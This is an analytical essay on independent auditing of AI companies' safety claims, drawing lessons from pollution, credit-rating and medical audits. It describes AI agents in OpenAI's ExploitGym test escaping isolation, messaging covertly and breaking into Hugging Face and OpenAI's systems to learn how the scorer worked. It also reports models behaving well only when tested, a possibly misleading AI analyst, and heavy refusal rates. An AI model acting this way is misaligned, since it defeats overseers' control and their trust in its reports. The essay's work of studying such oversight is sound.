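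Fixing a test beforehand restrains the tester, but it can help the party being tested. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming, under both the old and new rules, and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Banks knew roughly what a rating agency's model looked for and could assemble a bond that just qualified. The safest combination seems to be a publicly known method with a time or sample that the tested party can't predict, as in the engineering colleges' surprise visits. The problem is worse with AI models if they can tell when someone is testing them.

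Wider access to data lets more people look for mistakes, but the Harvard researchers could not publish medical records, and AI companies also have reasons to keep some test results private, such as those on biological weapons. The reanalysis showed that an outside team can examine confidential data thoroughly without releasing it, although everyone else then has to trust whoever chose the team.

Checkers also make mistakes. In 2002 the Health Effects Institute announced that another study it had sponsored, on daily deaths, had overstated the effect of pollution. According to the Los Angeles Times (2002), the estimated increase in deaths for each extra 10 micrograms of particles fell from 0.4 per cent to 0.2 per cent. The newspaper expected industry groups to use the revision to support their case. An institute that wanted only to defend the regulator would have been slower to publish it,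 so the correction is also some evidence that the institute's other results were not tailored to suit the regulator.

Of these cases, only the air pollution reanalysis began with a claim of danger, and that claim came from university scientists, not from the industry causing the pollution. None of the evidence covers a company warning about its own product. The methods should still work for such a company, because a check can expose exaggeration as easily as concealment if the checker gains nothing from either. For example, an auditor who is paid more for matching a second reading has no reason to overstate the danger.

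### Accurate claims and believed claims

Nearly all of this evidence is about whether checks make claims more accurate. Cochrane compared studies with other studies, Kaplan and Irvin counted positive results, and neither examined whether anyone's trust changed. The air pollution case is the most useful for judging whether checks change what people believe, because people on several sides reacted publicly to the reanalysis.

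Supporters of the EPA's standard were delighted, and the president of the American Lung Association said, "This research vindicates EPA," according to Truckinginfo's *New Diesel Research Said to Vindicate EPA*. Glenn Keller, the head of the engine makers' association, had not yet studied the research but said that "certainly there is some connection" between particles and health, and asked whether there was a level below which particles did little harm. That was a considerable concession from an industry that faced large costs, and it moved the argument to a question that research could answer.

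The reanalysis did not persuade committed opponents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Ongoing Clean Air Debate*, from a think tank that campaigns against regulation, maintained that the newer research had "only reinforced the original doubts" about the need for a standard. Thirteen years after the reanalysis, Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, subpoenaed the same data, as Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data* (2013) reported. Smith wanted "independent" scientists to evaluate them. The House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena* replied that 30 researchers had already spent three years doing so.

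In 1997 critics had complained that no outsider could check the studies. By 2013 they were complaining that only "a select few" could, in the words of a letter published by the House Science Committee (2013). Some of this was surely politics, and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years* notes that many later studies had confirmed the findings. But the critics also raised a real point of principle, because a citizen who distrusts the EPA, Harvard and the institute's panel gets no help from an examination that those bodies arranged, however good it was.

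The public statements probably understate the reanalysis's effect, because people who comment publicly usually have a position to defend. Judges, journalists and officials without one may have taken more notice, but nobody surveyed them. The sponsors' behaviour is another clue. The Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists the EPA, Ford, General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen as sponsors. Vehicle makers have kept funding the institute for 25 years after it confirmed results that led to stricter rules for them. They may simply want a say in the institute's work, but they would hardly pay for research they thought was rigged.

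Investors relied on credit ratings even when they were wrong, partly because regulators had written ratings into the rules that banks and pension funds must follow. A check can thus have legitimacy it hasn't earned, and its audience has no way to notice until losses occur.

In Gujarat the audience was a single regulator. Before the experiment, its officials thought the audits so inaccurate that they reviewed them mostly as a formality. Discounting the audits was sensible, but it meant that an honest auditor had no more influence than one who made up the figures. Duflo and her colleagues did not ask the officials whether they trusted the new reports more, but they found that the dirtiest plants cut their pollution. The owners had no reason to do this unless they expected the regulator to believe the reports. The new system needed no broader trust than that, since people living downstream of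 those plants got somewhat cleaner water without having heard of the audits.

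## Outside checks on AI companies' safety claims

AI companies still choose their own auditors, unlike factories in Gujarat under the new rules. OpenAI and Anthropic decide which evaluators to admit and negotiate with each one what it may examine and publish. Even so, outsiders saw far more of the companies' work in late 2026 than a year earlier, and legislators have begun to make some of this scrutiny compulsory.

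### Reports, reviews and visits

Most checks start from a document that the company has written. AI companies usually publish test results with each major model, and some now write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. An AI company might argue that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that its safeguards would stop any attempt, or that the model has no inclination to try. Evaluators can test for weakness fairly directly, but the argument from weakness no longer holds once models improve enough. Inclination is much harder to test, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

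Outside reviewers look for weak steps in a company's safety argument. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, to review a report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage people's work. Anthropic rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR (2025) read drafts with and without redactions, and its requests for further evidence led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR still had to assume that Anthropic had answered many questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review.

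Some reviews find problems with the company's claims. In March, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again working from an unredacted copy. In a separate review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of AI models automating research and development. Anthropic prepared changes to its report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one and explained the differences, which let readers see what the company had got wrong as well as the corrected version.

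Reviewing one company at a time can make the most open company look the most dangerous. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would escape the companies' control, and documented dozens of incidents of misbehaviour across the industry.

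Rival companies can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own alignment tests on each other's released models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

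A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to report them, so Anthropic's praise for o3 went against its own interest. However, both companies benefit if the public thinks the industry can police itself, and either could have ended the exchange if the other had been too harsh. They also tested models already on sale, while most of their warnings concern later models.

Government institutes that test AI models have no product to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements, in some cases before release. In 2025 the American centre found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one working day. Companies can't cut off these institutes' income, but they can stop cooperating, and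 a new government can change an institute's priorities.

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers, gives several reasons why this is too late. Some of the worst accidents could happen while a company is using a model internally, and the danger depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. Models may also notice that they are being tested. Apollo points out that tests just before release could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved.

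Embedded evaluators work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work as embedded evaluators and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and internal tools, but can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and with the consulting firm Accenture.

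OpenAI let in evaluators from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire a month later. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to control them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, a right the paper calls "meta-transparency". Transluce has six weeks on site to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

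On 12 September, Altman matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access, but researchers complain in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that OpenAI's pilot falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI instead presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Companies pledged in the Accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, which is less than Altman promised.

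### The Hugging Face investigation

The Hugging Face break-in is the best-documented case of outsiders examining what went wrong inside an AI company. In early July 2026 OpenAI ran a test called ExploitGym, in which each AI agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw. The test's designers estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs could not be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages in a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

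OpenAI decided who could investigate, and admitted Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be untrustworthy. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three expected to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. After they raised questions about gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, giving them six days in total.

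The extra visits changed their findings. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They then learned that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was an agent's name and not a stage in one of the agents' projects, as they had thought. A second agent that took the same name had coordinated hundreds of others.

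To check whether the new data were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board, although many transcripts had small parts missing.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such inquiries, and OpenAI added one about whether the test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not look into how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. They also had to leave out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after the agreed period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how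 its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives that period as 7 to 13 July. METR says it began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They also had to request data instead of searching OpenAI's systems themselves. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to analyse them. That model was also behind the remaining 5 per cent or so of the attacking agents. It sometimes described malicious behaviour too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

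METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also admitted that, while drafting and editing, it had considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but it stood by its conclusions.

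OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the same day. According to the report, the security firm CrowdStrike helped validate its main findings. METR had not seen the report beforehand, and checking it was outside the scope of METR's work.

Readers disagreed about the value of the investigation. In the comments on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that it was not independent because OpenAI controlled both the redactions and any future access. Another thought it was limited but much better than a report from OpenAI alone. The findings were unflattering despite OpenAI's control. But because OpenAI chose the questions, the public learned a lot about what the agents had done and little about whether similar agents would do it again.

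The first reader wanted a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes whether or not the airline agrees. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that companies log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers or at least with their review.

### A plan for regular audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system to replace these improvised arrangements. Auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before release. They would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to chatbots.

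Brundage and colleagues' main proposal is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which rate how much confidence an audit justifies. At lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the company. At the top level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues equate level 1 with the best practice of early 2026 and recommend it for all developers of the most capable AI. They want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. Higher levels should remove the need for good-faith assumptions like those METR made in 2025.

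Auditors would need access to staff, models' internal workings, training methods, and records of how the company uses its computing power. Very sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where only some of the auditors would see it. The auditors' conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed, because a company can alter a model within days of an audit.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want an official oversight body modelled on the one that supervises accountants who audit American public companies. Payment is the least settled part of the plan. They say ways of making auditors less dependent on the companies they audit should be "urgently explored",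 but their main recommendations don't choose one.

Many of the contributors work for organisations, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, that could conduct audits or sell related services, so they too have an interest in the proposal. That is a reason to examine closely how much auditing they recommend, but it does not weaken their point that outsiders can't judge confidential evidence without seeing it.

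### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Legislators removed an earlier draft's requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, so the law doesn't require regular outside checks of what companies say about managing risk.

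A company's own staff are an important check on its safety claims. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to responsible managers. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. Whistleblowers don't need a company's invitation, and they can know about problems that it would never show an evaluator. But the protection covers only some employees, and it may not extend to someone who goes to the press instead of the authorities. Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares in OpenAI to keep his freedom to criticise the company, which suggests how much a legal right to speak could matter.

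New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same revenue threshold and also requires published safety frameworks. Companies will have only 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, and fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation. The state has opened registration for the companies the act covers.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement begins in 2028. Gujarat's experience suggests the law will achieve little if developers can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one each year.

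The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model's sale. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some lawyers argue that it therefore does not cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

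Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would turn some voluntary American practices into law. The five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can build its successors, and control over the pace of development at the frontier. The government could block training that it considered too risky, and companies would have to let outsiders test their models. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation, but a law could give evaluators similar powers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his ideas have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

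### How the arrangements compare

The table applies the features that mattered in pollution audits, credit ratings and medical trials.

| Arrangement | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who sees the data | Is the test fixed beforehand? | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own report | Nobody | The company | Company staff | Only if the company commits itself | Leaks, accidents or later outside tests |
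| Anthropic and OpenAI tests, 2025 | Each company, by agreement | Each company | Each other's models, but not each other's files | Mostly; each used its own existing tests | The rival publishes them |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models | Three investigators | Dates and questions, but not methods | Investigators trace a sample of messages; no second team |
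| Embedded evaluators | The company | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR's policy is to take no fee | Evaluators, within agreed limits | Scope agreed at the start | Evaluators publish, subject to redactions |
| Government institutes | The government, if the company cooperates | Taxpayers | Institute staff, as agreed | Varies | The institute tells the company, and sometimes the public |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Nobody | The company | The state sees incident reports; the public sees the framework | The company writes its own framework | Whistleblowers, incident reports and state enforcement |
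| Illinois audits from 2028 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | The auditor | Probably, against written standards | Depends on whether anyone checks the auditors |
| European Commission | The Commission | The EU | The Commission and its experts | The Commission decides | Appeals to the EU's courts |
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | Probably the company, with limits on shopping around | Unsettled | Auditors, with deep access | Standard process, with safeguards against gaming | A body that oversees auditors |

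Only the Commission can both choose the evaluator and compel the company to cooperate. A company can end any voluntary arrangement if it dislikes the results. As in Gujarat, this power matters more than the evaluator's character, so asking what METR would lose by annoying OpenAI is more useful than asking whether its staff are honest.

None of the arrangements routinely has a second team repeat part of the first team's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. A second team could re-examine a random fifth of the transcripts in an investigation like METR's, preferably with another developer's model. It would still depend on the company for the data, but it could catch errors caused by the first team's choices or its AI assistant.

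Setting the questions in advance is also less protective when the company helps write them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, and that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for a finding that merely embarrasses the company, so assessors need a deadline after which they can publish anyway.

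### Checking a warning

An audit can establish whether a company ran the tests it describes and whether a model failed them, so it can check the evidence behind some warnings as well as reassurances. If a company reports that an unreleased model deceived its testers, auditors can read the transcripts and repeat the test. But an audit alone cannot settle predictions, such as whether such models will escape human control within a decade.

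Anthropic could start by letting outside scientists see the trends behind its predictions, including results that count against them, so that the scientists can make their own predictions. Anyone who disputed a forecast would then have the same data as the company. Some details, such as methods for building biological weapons, would have to stay confidential, but a panel could examine them under a secrecy agreement, just as the team that reanalysed the Harvard air pollution data worked under one.

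Independent panels can also issue warnings. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which a large group of experts summarises the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel whose members must be independent of AI developers. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, which can lead to an evaluation. The Commission can act on the alert without first deciding whether it trusts Amodei.

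Recorded predictions make exaggeration costly if someone scores them later. A common method, the Brier score, takes the difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) and squares it, so lower scores are better. Suppose a company privately thinks that an event has a 10 per cent chance but announces 50 per cent to cause alarm. It can expect a score of 0.25. If it had announced its real opinion, it could expect 0.09:

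0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

Outsiders can check a prediction only if it concerns an event that someone can clearly recognise by a set date. Amodei's September warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet covers six to twelve months. By September 2027 everyone will know whether it has happened, but he said only that it might be possible, so he would not be proved wrong if it hadn't. He could make the claim testable by giving a probability that, by that date, agents will do something outside evaluators can measure, such as taking control of a certain number of computers on an isolated network.

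Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, and short-term accuracy may be a poor guide to long-term judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together experts on catastrophic risks and forecasters with excellent records. The median AI expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The forecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Records like these can reveal whether a company regularly exaggerates or independent forecasters are too complacent.

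### Objections to relying on auditors

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

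METR's critical review of Anthropic in May shows that these ties don't prevent it from finding fault, but one review can't show how often an evaluator softens a judgement to protect a friendship or its access. The field is small, and people who understand the most advanced models have often worked with the people who build them, so banning all such ties would exclude many of the available experts. Regulators could instead exclude evaluators with close ties to the team under review, as the Health Effects Institute did when it appointed its panel on air pollution.

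The funding of evaluators is a simpler problem to solve. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in AI evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has its own interest in AI's success. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. A levy on all large developers, paid into a fund run by an independent board, would resemble the arrangement in Gujarat. The companies would still pay for evaluation, but none could reward a lenient evaluator.

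Audits might also make people trust a company more than the evidence justifies, as credit ratings once did with mortgage-backed securities. An announcement that "independent experts" have examined a model may reach many people who never read about the limits on the experts' access. The LessWrong readers who refused to call METR's investigation independent were trying to prevent this. Assurance levels would help if companies had to state the level whenever they mentioned the audit. The right Apollo negotiated to explain publicly what it could not examine would also help. An audit that finds nothing because the auditors saw little should not count as a good result.

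The remaining worry is that compulsory audits would favour the companies that already have them. A hypothetical $10 million audit would cost a developer earning $500 million 2 per cent of its revenue, but one earning $50 billion only 0.02 per cent. Revenue thresholds like those in California and New York protect small firms, but a growing rival would bear the cost as soon as it crossed the threshold. The cost would matter little to Anthropic, which already pays for evaluators and is helping to build the industry that supplies them.

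Legislators can reduce this advantage by charging developers in proportion to revenue and letting evaluators who have never worked for the leading companies compete for the work. They could also require more of the developers with the most powerful models, which would burden Anthropic and OpenAI most. Sacks would prefer to rely on liability, which avoids these fixed costs. But a court can award damages only after someone has suffered harm, and a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it. Audits and liability can also work together, because the records that auditors collect could help an injured person prove that a company ignored a known danger.
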